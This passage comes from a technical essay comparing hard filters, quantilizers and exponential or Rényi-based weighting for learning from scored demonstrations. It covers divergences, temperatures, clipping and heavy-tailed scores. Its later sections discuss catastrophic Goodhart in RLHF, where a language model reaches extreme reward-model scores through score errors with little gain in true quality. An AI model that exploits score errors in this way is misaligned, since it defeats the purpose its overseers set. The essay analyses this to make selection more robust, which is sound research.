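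Advantage-weighted regression, or AWR, is nearly the same algorithm. Nair and colleagues say the two differ only in how they estimate values. AWR blends the observed rewards with the network's predictions, which reduces the effect of luck in a single recording. AWR also keeps old experience, so its base distribution is a mixture of all the policies that produced the data. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* derives its weights from a limit on the KL divergence and then holds the temperature constant.

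AWAC replaces the observed return with a network that estimates Q directly. The exponent is then affected by the network's errors instead of the luck of single outcomes. The baseline for the advantage also changes from the demonstrators to the policy being trained. Once that policy is much better than the demonstrators in some state, all the recorded actions there have negative advantages, so the state gets less weight.

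### The exact baseline

Even the demonstrators' average value isn't quite the right baseline if the aim is to leave the state frequencies alone. For that, the mean weight within each state has to be one:

average under B of exp((Q − b)/τ) = 1

Solving for b gives

b = τ · ln(average under B of exp(Q/τ))

which is τ times the logarithm of the state's own normalizer. In the state with values 0 and 1, this baseline is 0.62 at τ = 1, while the mean value is 0.5. The exact baseline is never below the mean. The gap between them is roughly the variance of the action values divided by 2τ, provided the values are close together compared with τ.

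In the table, the gap is the same in both states, so the advantage weights happen to balance. If the second state's values were 10 and 14 instead, its advantages would be −2 and +2. Its mean weight would be 3.76, against 1.13 in the first state, so it would get 77% of the total weight. Advantage weighting therefore still shifts emphasis towards states where the choice of action matters more. This could be useful, because mistakes there lose more reward. But errors in the value estimates also increase the spread of the advantages, so a state with erratic estimates can gain emphasis for no good reason.

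Nair and colleagues tried correcting for this by dividing each weight by an estimate of the normalizer. The results were much worse. On three tasks with a simulated hand, the success rates after further practice were:

| Task | Dividing by the estimated normalizer | Leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 84% | 98% |
| Opening a door | 0% | 95% |
| Moving an object | 0% | 54% |

They suspect that errors in the estimate outweighed the benefit of the correction. They also argue that the correction had little to offer, since the trained policy will visit states in different proportions from the dataset anyway. Both points are plausible, but the test is weak evidence about the exact normalizer. The estimate used only ten actions per state, drawn from the policy in training, whereas the normalizer in the derivation averages over the demonstrators' actions.

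### The units of the score

Unlike the hard filter, exponential weighting with a fixed temperature depends on the units of the score. With scores in minutes and τ = 5, the fastest of the ten drives has 1.22 times the weight of the second fastest. With scores in seconds and the same τ, it has 163,000 times the weight, so the clone learns almost entirely from that drive. The computation may also overflow, because the fastest drive's weight is exp(600/5) = exp(120), and the largest number that the common 32-bit floating-point format can hold is about exp(88.7).

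The scale of the rewards often depends on arbitrary choices by whoever wrote the task. Grigsby and Qi point out that it varies widely even between similar tasks in the same benchmark. One remedy is to normalize the scores by dividing them by some measure of their typical size before taking the exponential. MARWIL keeps a running average for this purpose. PopArt gets a similar effect by standardizing the output of the network that estimates the values.

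Normalizing sets the temperature relative to the spread of the scores. For the ten drives, the standard deviation is 2.87 minutes, so a temperature of 1 after normalization is equivalent to 2.87 minutes before it. This makes settings easier to transfer between tasks, but it loses one advantage of exponential weighting over the filter, which is that nearly equal scores get nearly equal weights. If the ten drives' times are spaced one second apart, then at τ = 5 minutes the fastest has 3% more weight than the slowest, and the clone sensibly imitates all of them. After normalization, at a temperature of 1, the fastest has 23 times the weight of the slowest, even though the differences are probably meaningless.

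Normalization also works poorly with outliers. If a faulty clock records 10,000 minutes for the fastest drive, the standard deviation rises to about 3,000. At a temperature of 1, that drive gets 76% of the probability, which is better than getting all of it, but the other nine drives each get about 2.7%, whether they score 9 or 1.

A variant in the AWAC code normalizes the weights themselves so that they sum to one (a softmax). If the sum runs over each training batch, a drive's weight depends on the other drives in the batch. A good drive counts for less in a batch of good drives than in a batch of bad ones, and in a batch of n, no drive can count for more than n times the average. Overall, this makes the tilt milder. Phan and colleagues study the equivalent procedure of drawing n samples from B and picking one with probability proportional to its weight. They prove that the resulting distribution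 is never further from B, by KL divergence, than the fully tilted distribution is.

### Clipping

The other common remedy is to clip, which means capping scores or weights at a fixed value. For an upper limit the two come to the same thing. Capping the weights at W is equivalent to capping the scores at τ · ln W:

min(exp(s/τ), W) = exp(min(s, τ · ln W)/τ)

The result is still an exponential tilt, but of the capped score, and it is optimal for that score. All scores above the cap are treated as equal. Capping the ten scores at 10 prevents the faulty clock from doing any harm, but capping them at 8 gives the top three drives the same weight. Grigsby and Qi note that clipping risks losing the differences between the best actions, which are often the ones of most interest.

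*Advantage-Weighted Regression* caps the weights at a fixed maximum. Larchenko clips advantages to the range from −2 to 2 before taking the exponential, so the weights lie between 0.14 and 7.39, and no frame is more than 55 times as likely to be loaded as any other. The lower limit also ensures that no frame disappears completely. (A cap on the weights limits the density ratio too, which matters for hidden costs.)

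In some tasks, the rewards put an upper limit on Q. In the tasks with simulated hands, rewards are never positive, so no action can have a true value above zero. Nair and colleagues therefore capped their estimates of Q at zero, and found that this made training slightly more stable. An estimate of +2 would certainly be wrong, and at their temperature of 0.3, an error of 2 would multiply the weight by almost 800.

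When the weights are capped, lowering the temperature τ makes exponential weighting behave more like a filter. With a cap of 20 and τ = 0.1, every action with an advantage above 0.30 has a weight of 20, while an action with an advantage of −0.30 has a weight of 0.05. Outside a narrow band around zero advantage, the weighting acts like a filter that keeps every action with a positive advantage.

Grigsby and Qi compared nine versions of exponential weighting on recorded data from three simulated robots. The versions using PopArt were especially unpredictable. On a hopping robot, one with a temperature of 1/3 had the best score of the nine, 3,622, and one with a temperature of 1/10 had the worst, 26. On a two-legged walking robot, the first scored 1,046 and the second scored 4,509. Grigsby and Qi concluded that a setting's rank on one task does little to predict its rank on another, and they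 used a binary filter for the rest of their experiments.

The three versions that clipped the advantages, at temperatures from 1/3 to 2, ranked in the top five on every task, while the three that used plain normalization never ranked above fifth. On this evidence, clipping is the safer default, although the comparison doesn't control for temperature because each remedy had its own range.

Zhou and Levine avoid the weights altogether, partly because weighted losses tend to be unstable. They train a policy that takes the desired advantage as an extra input. Call a high request y₊ and a low one y₋. If the advantage labels have bell-shaped noise with variance σ², the ratio of the policy's action probabilities under the two requests is proportional to exp((y₊ − y₋) · A/σ²). Multiplying the probabilities of an ordinary clone by this ratio, raised to a power w, gives the exponential tilt with

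τ = σ² / (w · (y₊ − y₋))

No example needs a huge weight in training, and the user can change the temperature afterwards by changing w. But this works only if the policy responds to the requested advantage. Zhou and Levine found that in a simple version, changing the requested advantage altered the actions less than half as much as changing the random noise from which the policy generates them. With their modified training, the requested advantage had a larger effect than the noise.

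## How far each rule moves from the demonstrations

Which rule stays closer to the demonstrations depends on the divergence used, as in the example of the ten drives. The filter's distance is nearly the same for every Rényi order, while the tilt's distance can range from small to infinite depending on the order.

### One distance for the filter, many for the tilt

A hard filter that keeps only whole demonstrations restricts B to a set, so its divergence is ln(1/q) at every order. Conversely, van Erven and Harremoës prove that if the divergence is finite and doesn't change with the order, then P must be B restricted to some set. That set need not be the top-scoring one. For example, keeping the two slowest drives also gives a divergence of ln 5 = 1.61.

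When the demonstration at the threshold is only partly kept, the KL divergence is slightly smaller than the max-divergence. With q = 0.25 on the ten drives, the three drives kept in whole or in part have density ratios of 4, 4 and 2, so the max-divergence is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and the KL divergence is 1.25.

The tilt's divergence varies a lot with the order. The divergence of order 0 is minus the logarithm of the probability, under B, of the outcomes that are possible under P, so it depends only on which outcomes P excludes. The tilt excludes none, so its divergence is zero at order 0, whatever the temperature, and increases with the order.

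Swapping the arguments of the KL divergence gives the reverse KL:

KL(B‖P) = Σ Bᵢ · ln(Bᵢ / Pᵢ)

The divergence KL(B ‖ π), where B is the distribution of demonstrations and π is the distribution a rule produces, is infinite for a filter that drops even one demonstration in a million. For the tilt, it equals ln Z − (average score under B)/τ. On the ten drives, this is 0.16 at τ = 5 and 2.66 at τ = 1.

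By reverse KL, the tilt is always closer to the demonstrations than the top-fraction rule is. But a small reverse KL ensures little more than that no demonstration disappears, so it is a poor guide to the danger of concentrating on a few behaviours. Suppose a dataset has a million demonstrations, and P takes 1% of the probability evenly from all of them and gives it to one. That demonstration is now about 10,000 times as likely as before, yet the reverse KL is only 0.01. The ordinary KL is 0.08, and the max-divergence is 9.2.

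(The names are a trap. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, call KL(P‖B) the forward divergence. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits under Single-Policy Concentrability*, call the same quantity the reverse one. Here "reverse KL" always means KL(B‖P).)

### Even scores and bell-shaped scores

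To simplify the comparison, we assume a very large dataset and q = 0.1. Under both rules, the density ratio depends only on the score, so the distribution of scores under B determines every distance. The distances are easy to work out when scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and when they follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). As before, λ = 1/τ.

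With even scores, the filter keeps everything from 0.9 to 1 and has an average of 0.95. For the tilt, if λ is about 10 or more, the density ratio at score s is very nearly λ · exp(−λ(1 − s)). This gives

average score ≈ 1 − 1/λ, KL(P‖B) ≈ ln λ − 1, largest ratio ≈ λ

With standard normal scores, the tilt shifts the bell curve up by λ without changing its width, so the average score becomes λ. The KL divergence is λ²/2, and the density ratio, exp(λs − λ²/2), grows without limit as the score s increases. With q = 0.1, the filter keeps scores above 1.282. Their average is the height of the original bell curve at that cutoff divided by q, or 0.1755/0.1 = 1.755.

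| Scores | Rule | Average score | KL(P‖B) | Order 2 | Largest ratio | KL(B‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Filter, q = 0.1 | 0.950 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 10 | infinite |
| Even | Tilt, same largest ratio | 0.900 | 1.303 | 1.609 | 10 | 2.70 |
| Even | Tilt, same average | 0.950 | 1.996 | 2.303 | 20 | 7.00 |
| Even | Tilt, same KL | 0.963 | 2.303 | 2.609 | 27.2 | 10.3 |
| Normal | Filter, q = 0.1 | 1.755 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 10 | infinite |
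| Normal | Tilt, same average | 1.755 | 1.540 | 3.080 | no limit | 1.54 |
| Normal | Tilt, same KL | 2.146 | 2.303 | 4.605 | no limit | 2.30 |

Each rule wins by the measure for which it is optimal. With even scores and a largest ratio of 10, the filter averages 0.950 and the tilt 0.900. With equal KL divergence the tilt leads by 0.963 to 0.950, though for that extra 0.013 its largest ratio nearly triples. With normal scores there is no tilt to put in the "same largest ratio" row, because any tilt at all has an unlimited ratio. (A finite dataset does have a largest ratio.)

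The normal tilt's 2.146 is also the most that any method could reach. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, shows that if the scores under B have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², then for every P

gain in average score ≤ √(2σ² · KL(P‖B))

A KL divergence of 2.303 therefore allows an improvement of at most √4.605 = 2.146 standard deviations, whatever the training algorithm, and the filter achieves 82% of that.

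The fairest comparison is perhaps between rules with equal average scores. For two normal distributions of equal width, the divergence formula that van Erven and Harremoës give reduces to D_α = αλ²/2, or 1.540 · α in this case. This exceeds the filter's 2.303 above an order of about 1.5, so exponential weighting is closer to the demonstrations below that order and the filter is closer above it. With evenly distributed scores, the crossing is at order 2. With normal scores, it falls as the filter gets stricter, from about 2.2 at q = 0.5 to 1.3 at q = 0.01. Exponential weighting therefore stays closer to the data by KL divergence in these examples, but not always by the Rényi divergence of order 2.

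The order-2 divergence, D₂, is useful in practice because it measures how much data the weights leave. A standard estimate of the effective number of demonstrations is N · exp(−D₂), where N is the actual number. With 1,000 demonstrations, the filter leaves 100. The tilt with the same average score also leaves about 100 if the scores are evenly distributed, but only about 46 if they are normally distributed. In the normal case, the tilt's KL divergence is a third lower than the filter's, so someone using the KL column to judge the risk of overfitting would wrongly conclude that the tilt is safer.

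### Longer behaviours

Task length also affects the rules differently. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that Rényi divergences of every order add up over independent components. Suppose a drive consists of n similar junctions, drivers choose independently at each, and the drive's score is the sum of the scores at the junctions. The exponential of a sum is a product, so tilting whole drives is the same as tilting the choice at each junction separately. The divergence for the whole drive is then n times the divergence at one junction. At a fixed temperature, tilting moves drives with forty junctions twice as far from the demonstrations as drives with twenty.

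Filtering whole drives moves a total distance of ln(1/q) from the demonstrations, whatever the length of the drives. On longer drives, the filter changes the choice at a typical junction less, because luck at the other junctions has more influence on which drives are kept. Neither this behaviour nor that of exponential weighting is obviously right, but a temperature that worked on short tasks can be far too low on long ones, while the same q gives the same total distance on both.

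### A Rényi penalty joins the two rules

Jessica Taylor, who introduced quantilizers, pointed out that both rules belong to one family. Let an agent choose P to maximize

expected score under P − γ · D_α(P‖B)

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. At order 1 the penalty is the KL divergence, so the answer is the exponential tilt with temperature γ. At infinite order the answer is a quantilizer. Whatever largest ratio one settles on, the hard filter is the best distribution with that ratio, so only q remains to choose. Raising q slightly lowers the average kept score at a rate of (average kept score − threshold)/q, and lowers the penalty at a rate of γ/q. If the scores vary continuously, the best q therefore satisfies

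average kept score − threshold = γ

A penalty strength of γ = 0.05 gives q = 0.1 when scores are evenly distributed, but γ must be 0.47 when they are normally distributed. Taylor warned that at any finite order, P may still make some actions much more likely than B does.

van Erven and Harremoës show that for orders above 1 the divergence is not convex in P, so a mixture of two distributions can have a larger divergence than the corresponding average of their divergences. A penalty on the divergence therefore can't produce some reasonable distributions at any value of γ. For example, on the ten drives, the hard filter with q = 0.25 has an average score of 9.2. Under a penalty of infinite order, it beats q = 0.2, which averages 9.5, only if γ is at least 1.34, and it beats q = 0.3, which averages 9, only if γ is at most 1.10, so no γ makes it the best choice. It is better to derive the intermediate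 rules from a limit on the divergence, which avoids this problem because the set of distributions within the limit is convex for every order from 1 up.

### The weights in between

Take an order α above 1, let ε be the limit, and write rᵢ for the density ratio Pᵢ/Bᵢ. The condition D_α(P‖B) ≤ ε is the same as

Σ Bᵢ · rᵢ^α ≤ exp((α − 1) · ε)

Suppose P is the best distribution within the limit and uses the limit up. Move a small amount δ of probability from behaviour i to behaviour j. The expected score changes by δ · (sⱼ − sᵢ), and the left-hand side above changes by about δ · α · (rⱼ^(α−1) − rᵢ^(α−1)). If some pair offered more score per unit of that sum than another pair did, one could trade one move against the other and come out ahead. At the optimum the rate is therefore the same for all pairs of kept behaviours:

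sⱼ − sᵢ = κ · (rⱼ^(α−1) − rᵢ^(α−1))

for some constant κ > 0. It follows that s − κ · r^(α−1) has the same value for every kept behaviour. Call it t, and solve for r.

What about the dropped behaviours? With α above 1, r^(α−1) is zero at r = 0, so the first sliver of probability uses up none of the limit. Including a behaviour is then worthwhile whenever its score is above t. Together these give

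P/B is proportional to max(s − t, 0)^(1/(α−1))

At order 2 the exponent is 1, so the weights rise linearly from the threshold. At order 3 they rise as the square root of the distance above the threshold. At infinite order the exponent is 0, so every behaviour above the threshold gets the same weight. This is the hard filter, whose exact definition also allows partial weight at the threshold.

Towards order 1 the exponent grows without limit and the threshold runs off towards minus infinity. Setting t = c − τ/(α − 1) for a constant c makes the weights proportional to

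[1 + (α − 1)(s − c)/τ]^(1/(α−1))

which approaches exp((s − c)/τ), the exponential rule.

Pichler and Schlotter (2018), in *Entropy Based Risk Measures*, study the same maximum with financial losses in place of scores, and credit the formula for the weights to earlier work by Dentcheva and colleagues. They prove that if the limit stays the same and the order rises, the highest achievable average can only fall or stay where it is. The reason is that a given P has a larger divergence at a higher order, so fewer distributions fit within the limit. For even scores and a limit of ln 10, the whole family looks like this:

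| Order α | Exponent | Share of data kept | Average score | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (exponential) | 100% | 0.963 | 27.2 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 46% | 0.962 | 23.9 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 17% | 0.958 | 17.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 13% | 0.956 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 12% | 0.954 | 12.9 |
| Infinite | 0 | 10% | 0.950 | 10 |

Each row measures the limit at its own order. Going from the exponential rule to order 2 gives up about half of the exponential rule's small lead in average score and lowers the largest ratio from 27 to 15. For normal scores, order 2 reaches an average of 1.87 and keeps 17% of the data. The ratio still has no upper limit in this case, but it grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially.

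With a limit of ln 5, the order-2 rule gives the three fastest of the ten drives 62%, 33% and 4.5% of the probability and drops the rest. Its average is 9.58, compared with 9.5 for keeping the top two and 9.71 for the tilt.

These rules drop demonstrations only if the limit is loose enough. For order 2 and uniformly distributed scores, a limit below ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29 puts t below the lowest score, so every demonstration is kept. The hard filter drops some demonstrations at any q below 1.

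*Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk* (2026) lists the maximum's standard properties for orders from 1 to infinity: doubling all the scores doubles it, and adding a constant to the scores adds the same constant to it. So for the entire family, fixing a divergence limit gives the same P whether the scores are in minutes or seconds, unlike fixing a temperature.

Below order 1, the approach fails for unbounded scores because the maximum is infinite, as Pichler and Schlotter prove. At these orders, moving a small amount of probability to an arbitrarily rare behaviour barely increases the divergence, much as in the example with a million demonstrations. If rare behaviours can have arbitrarily high scores, the average therefore has no upper limit.

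### f-divergences and Tsallis entropy

Researchers in reinforcement learning reached the same weights by another route. An f-divergence is any distance of the form

D_f(P‖B) = Σ Bᵢ · f(Pᵢ / Bᵢ)

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Taking f(r) = r · ln r gives the KL divergence, f(r) = (r − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, and f(r) = −ln r gives the reverse KL. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is ln(1 + chi-squared), so a limit on one is a limit on the other. The same goes for any other order and the matching power of the density ratio. Penalties on the two are not interchangeable in this way, since a logarithm changes how fast the penalty grows.

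*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), a paper on training language models on human preferences, gives the best distribution for a penalty on any well-behaved f-divergence. The density ratio r comes from subtracting a constant from the score, dividing by the strength of the penalty, and applying the inverse of the slope f′. Whether a rule ever drops a behaviour therefore depends on the slope of f at r = 0. For chi-squared the slope is −2, so a behaviour with a low enough score gets zero probability, while for KL it is minus infinity, so every behaviour keeps some probability.

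The slope at zero is also minus infinity for the reverse KL, but the resulting weights look quite different from exponential ones:

P/B = τ / (x − s)

where x is a number just above the highest score, chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. On the ten drives at τ = 1, this gives the fastest drive 74% of the probability and the slowest 1.1%. The tilt at τ = 1 gives them 63% and 0.008%. Penalizing the reverse KL thus protects the worst demonstrations much better than exponential weighting does, and concentrates more on the best one as well. It is hard to think of a purpose in imitation learning for which that would be the ideal combination.

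Brekelmans and colleagues work with α-divergences, which are f-divergences based on powers of the density ratio. They find an optimum of the form B · [1 + (α − 1)u]₊^(1/(α−1)), where u is the score minus a constant, divided by the penalty's temperature, and the subscript plus means that negative values count as zero. This is the intermediate rule above. They also show that when B is uniform, the penalty matches Tsallis entropy up to scaling and a constant. Tsallis entropy comes from statistical physics and replaces the logarithm in ordinary entropy with a power:

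S(p) = (k / (n − 1)) · (1 − Σ pᵢⁿ)

Here n is the entropic index (usually written q) and k is a constant. *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization* (2017) introduced the case n = 2 with k = 1/2 as a bonus for a reinforcement-learning policy. Under the resulting policy, an action's probability is linear in its value above a threshold and zero below it. The overview *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the index as a way to adjust policies from dense to sparse, and lists more stable learning and automatic pruning of bad actions among the reported benefits.

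The Tsallis and Rényi families give different results as their parameters go to infinity. *Generalized Munchausen Reinforcement Learning using Tsallis KL Divergence* (2023) notes that an infinite index of Tsallis entropy means no regularization, so the policy takes the best action. An infinite Rényi order under a fixed limit on the divergence gives the hard filter. Tsallis entropy uses powers of probabilities, which are at most 1, so the entropy term vanishes at a high index. Rényi divergence uses powers of density ratios, which become very large when a ratio exceeds 1, so limiting the divergence at a high order caps the ratios.

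The index used to label a policy also depends on the convention. According to *q-exponential family for policy optimization* (2024), the linear-above-threshold policy has index 2 under the Tsallis entropy but index −1 in one common parametrization of the α-divergence. As with the temperature, readers have to convert the index before comparing papers.

### Small steps, and the case for order 2

When P stays close to B, the choice among smooth f-divergences hardly matters. *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (2018) shows that they all lead to weights linear in the advantage when the temperature is high, because every smooth f is approximately a parabola near r = 1. This includes the exponential rule, since exp(s/τ) is close to 1 + s/τ when τ is large. A follow-up, *Entropic Regularization of Markov Decision Processes* (2019), finds that a common recipe, which fits values by squared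 error and then reweights actions by advantage, is equivalent to a chi-squared (order 2) penalty, so some people have been using that penalty without choosing it.

The hard filter is an exception, because it raises the average score less than a tilt with the same KL divergence. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and q = 0.99, the filter drops the worst 1% and raises the average from 0.500 to 0.505. A tilt with the same KL divergence of 0.01 raises it to 0.541, eight times the gain. At q = 0.5 the averages are 0.75 for the filter and 0.82 for the tilt, and by q = 0.1 they are almost equal. Light filtering is therefore a poor choice if KL divergence is the concern.

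It is less settled whether KL divergence is the right measure to limit. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues for the chi-squared divergence when a system learns from a fixed dataset, and proves a lower bound against KL-regularized methods in that setting. The intuition is that KL penalizes large density ratios only lightly, and these ratios occur for behaviours with few examples in the data, where the estimated scores are least reliable. This fits the table of normal scores.

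Zhao and colleagues give some grounds for keeping KL. They note that it is the only divergence that is both an f-divergence, which is easy to estimate from samples, and a Bregman divergence, which suits large-scale optimization. They also lower each estimated score by an amount that reflects its uncertainty before tilting. They prove that with this correction the amount of data needed grows only as 1/(error), even if the data cover little beyond what the best policy does. But "best" and "error" here are measured by the score minus the KL penalty, not by the score alone, so this result doesn't refute the case for chi-squared. It does suggest that correcting the scores can partly replace a stricter divergence.

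### Pass or fail

All these differences disappear if the score is just 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose 60% of the demonstrations succeed. A filter with q = 0.8 that breaks ties at random keeps all the successes and half the failures, so 75% of the demonstrations it keeps are successes. Exponential weighting multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/τ). The odds under B are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so setting τ = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 doubles them to 3, which also gives 75%.

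The two distributions are the same in every detail, since neither rule changes the proportions among the successes or among the failures. In general, if a share p of the demonstrations succeeds and q is above p, the matching temperature satisfies

exp(1/τ) = (1 − p) / (q − p)

As q falls to p, the right-hand side goes to infinity and τ goes to zero. Below p, the filter keeps only successes, so lowering q further changes nothing. Both rules, and the intermediate ones, therefore produce the same line of distributions, from plain imitation to imitating only successes. The one difference is that the filter reaches the end of the line at q = p, while the tilt only approaches it.

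(If the filter picks the surviving failures once and deletes the others, the match holds only on average over that choice. For the averaged distribution with q = 0.8, nothing drops out, so the reverse KL is finite, at 0.054.)

An experiment with pass/fail scores and a single base distribution therefore can't show that one rule is better than the other, only that one was tuned better. The shape of the weights matters only when there are at least three distinct scores.

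With several states, the equivalence holds in each state separately, but one setting of the tilt no longer matches the filter in all of them. Suppose 60% of the recorded actions succeed at one junction and 10% at another. Filtering in each state with q = 0.5 doubles the probability of success up to a maximum of 1, which gives 100% and 20%. A tilt that multiplies the odds by 4 gives 86% and 31%. To match the filter at the second junction, the tilt would have to multiply the odds by 2.25, but no finite factor reaches 100% at the first.

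## What happens at the highest scores

When a dataset has many distinct scores, the shape of the weights matters most at the top of the ranking. Take the filter with q = 0.1 and the tilt with λ = 1.755, which have the same average on standard normal scores. Above the filter's cut-off of 1.28, its density ratio stays at 10 while the tilt's keeps growing:

| Score s | Filter's ratio at s | Tilt's ratio at s | Probability above s under B | Under the filter | Under the tilt |
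|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 1.4 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.081 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.2 | 0.023 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 10 | 42 | 0.0013 | 0.013 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 10 | 240 | 0.00003 | 0.0003 | 0.012 |

The tilt's ratio is higher than the filter's above a score of 2.19. About one behaviour in 32,000 scores above 4 under B, compared with one in 3,200 under the filter and one in 81 under the tilt. The tilt balances these extremes with more mediocre behaviour. About 32% of its probability is below the filter's cut-off, where the filter leaves none, and 4% is below the median.

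This trade-off is worth making only if behaviours that score above 4 really are excellent and haven't just been scored too highly.

### When a tilt exists

The tilt exists only if Z, the average of exp(λs) under B, is finite. That depends on how quickly high scores become rare.

If the scores have an upper limit, Z and the largest density ratio are finite for every λ. Z is also finite for every λ if the scores are normally distributed, because their tail shrinks faster than exp(λs) grows.

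Exponential tails are a borderline case. Suppose the probability of exceeding s is exp(−s). Then for λ below 1, Z and the average tilted score both equal 1/(1 − λ), which is 2 at λ = 0.5, 10 at λ = 0.9 and 100 at λ = 0.99. Lowering the temperature, 1/λ, from 1.11 to 1.01 multiplies the average score by ten. At a temperature of 1, Z is infinite and the tilted distribution doesn't exist.

A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. One example is the Pareto distribution with index a, in which scores start at 1 and the probability of exceeding s is s^(−a). For heavy-tailed scores, Z is infinite for every positive λ, so no tilt exists. The hard filter always exists, and its average score is finite whenever the average under B is finite. If B is Pareto with index 1.5, its average score is 3, and the filter with q = 0.1 keeps scores above 4.64, which average 13.9.

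The intermediate rules, which limit a Rényi divergence of order α, need a condition in between. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the weights assuming that the average of |s|^(α/(α−1)) is finite. At order 2 this means a finite variance, which the Pareto distribution with index 1.5 lacks. For that distribution, the average is finite only when α is above 3.

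### One outlier in a thousand

On a finite dataset, exponential weighting runs without complaint even if the scores come from a distribution that has no tilt.

Among 1,000 scores from the Pareto distribution with index 1.5, the top two are typically near 100 and 63. At τ = 1 the top demonstration has about 10^16 times the weight of the second. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation, which is about 5 here, barely helps, since the top demonstration still gets 99.9% of the weight. Even at τ = 10 it gets about 91%. The filter with q = 0.1 keeps 100 demonstrations and gives each of them 1%. (Among 1,000 standard normal scores the top one is typically near 3.1, and the tilt with λ = 1.755 gives it about 5%.)

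More data doesn't solve this when the scores are Pareto-distributed, because there is no ideal tilt for the weighted demonstrations to approach, as there is with normal scores. The largest score keeps growing with the dataset and is typically near 10,000 in a million demonstrations. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) gives a similar example with 10,000 draws each from a normal and a heavy-tailed distribution. The normal draws span a range of less than 10, while the heavy-tailed draws include values around 400.

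### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

An extreme score is a problem mainly when it is wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as

s = v + x

where v is the true quality of the behaviour and x is the error. Their setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to get high scores from a learned reward model, usually with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model.

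They prove that if the scores are heavy-tailed under B, some distribution P has an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence from B as small as one likes. To construct it, choose a high threshold t and a constant c. Raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, and scale down everything else to make room. The scores above t now contribute at least c to the average. The divergence is at most about

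(c/t) · ln(1/B(s > t))

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t. So as t increases, the divergence goes to zero while the contribution to the average stays at c or more.

For the Pareto distribution with index 1.5, c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, scores above a million have a probability of one in a billion under B and one in 100,000 under P. The average score rises from 3 under B to about 33 under P, but the KL divergence is only 0.00008. The objective therefore has no maximum with a KL penalty of any fixed strength.

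If v is light-tailed, a small KL divergence keeps the average of v close to its average under B. (Mroueh's square-root bound is a special case.) So when the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can get an enormous score with almost no gain in quality. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The result doesn't require the error to be independent of the quality, but it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may well find other high-scoring policies.

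They also prove a reassuring result for light tails. If v and x are independent and light-tailed, and v has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the average of v without limit. The exponential weights give a simple explanation:

exp((v + x)/τ) = exp(v/τ) · exp(x/τ)

Because x is independent of v, the average of the second factor is the same at every level of quality, and normalizing the weights cancels it. Tilting by the noisy score therefore affects v the same way as tilting by v at the same temperature. This argument requires the tilt to exist at every temperature, so it can't cover exponential tails, which the paper's definition counts as light.

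### Strict thresholds

Kwa and colleagues then replace the KL penalty with a threshold. They keep every behaviour that scores at least t and let t rise, which is the hard filter as q goes to zero. They assume that x and v are independent. If x is heavy-tailed and the tail of v is sufficiently lighter, the average of v among the kept behaviours returns to its value under B. If the tail of x is lighter than every exponential and v has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

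A behaviour of quality v passes the threshold t if its error is at least t − v, so a better behaviour can pass with a smaller error. With standard normal errors, a behaviour with v = 1 passes a threshold of 2 about 7 times as often as one with v = 0, and a threshold of 4 about 43 times as often. With Pareto errors of index 1.5 and a threshold of 100, it passes only 1.015 times as often. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of quality, because a worse behaviour is almost as likely to have an error large enough to reach it.

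Errors with an exponential tail again lie in between. If their scale is b, one extra unit of quality multiplies the chance of passing a high threshold by exp(1/b), however high it is. A strict filter on the score therefore has the same effect on v as an exponential tilt of v at temperature b. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for bounded true rewards.

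Heavy-tailed errors make the choice of q important because stricter filtering mostly selects for larger errors. Suppose a large set of drives is half careful and half careless, careful drives deserve 5 more points than careless ones, and every score includes a Pareto error of index 1.5. Of the top 53% of drives by score, 94% are careful. That share falls to 74% in the top 6%, 61% in the top 1.4%, and 52% in the top 0.1%.

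The share never falls below 50%, however, because with independent errors a careful drive is always at least as likely to pass as a careless one. Exponential weighting doesn't favor careless drives either. But at τ = 1, in a dataset of 1,000 such drives, it typically puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring one, which is only slightly more likely to be careful than careless.

### Errors that depend on quality

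Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues write that it seems not to hold in practice. Without it, stricter selection can make results worse even when errors are normally distributed. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers the case where the scores of correct answers and the scores of wrong answers each follow a normal distribution. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, the very highest scores go mostly to wrong answers. As the number of sampled answers grows, the accuracy of picking the top-scoring one therefore rises at first and then falls.

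The filter and the tilt have the same problem. Suppose half the behaviours are good, with an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The other half are bad, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. For three filters, the table gives the share of good behaviour they keep, and the share under a tilt with the same average score:

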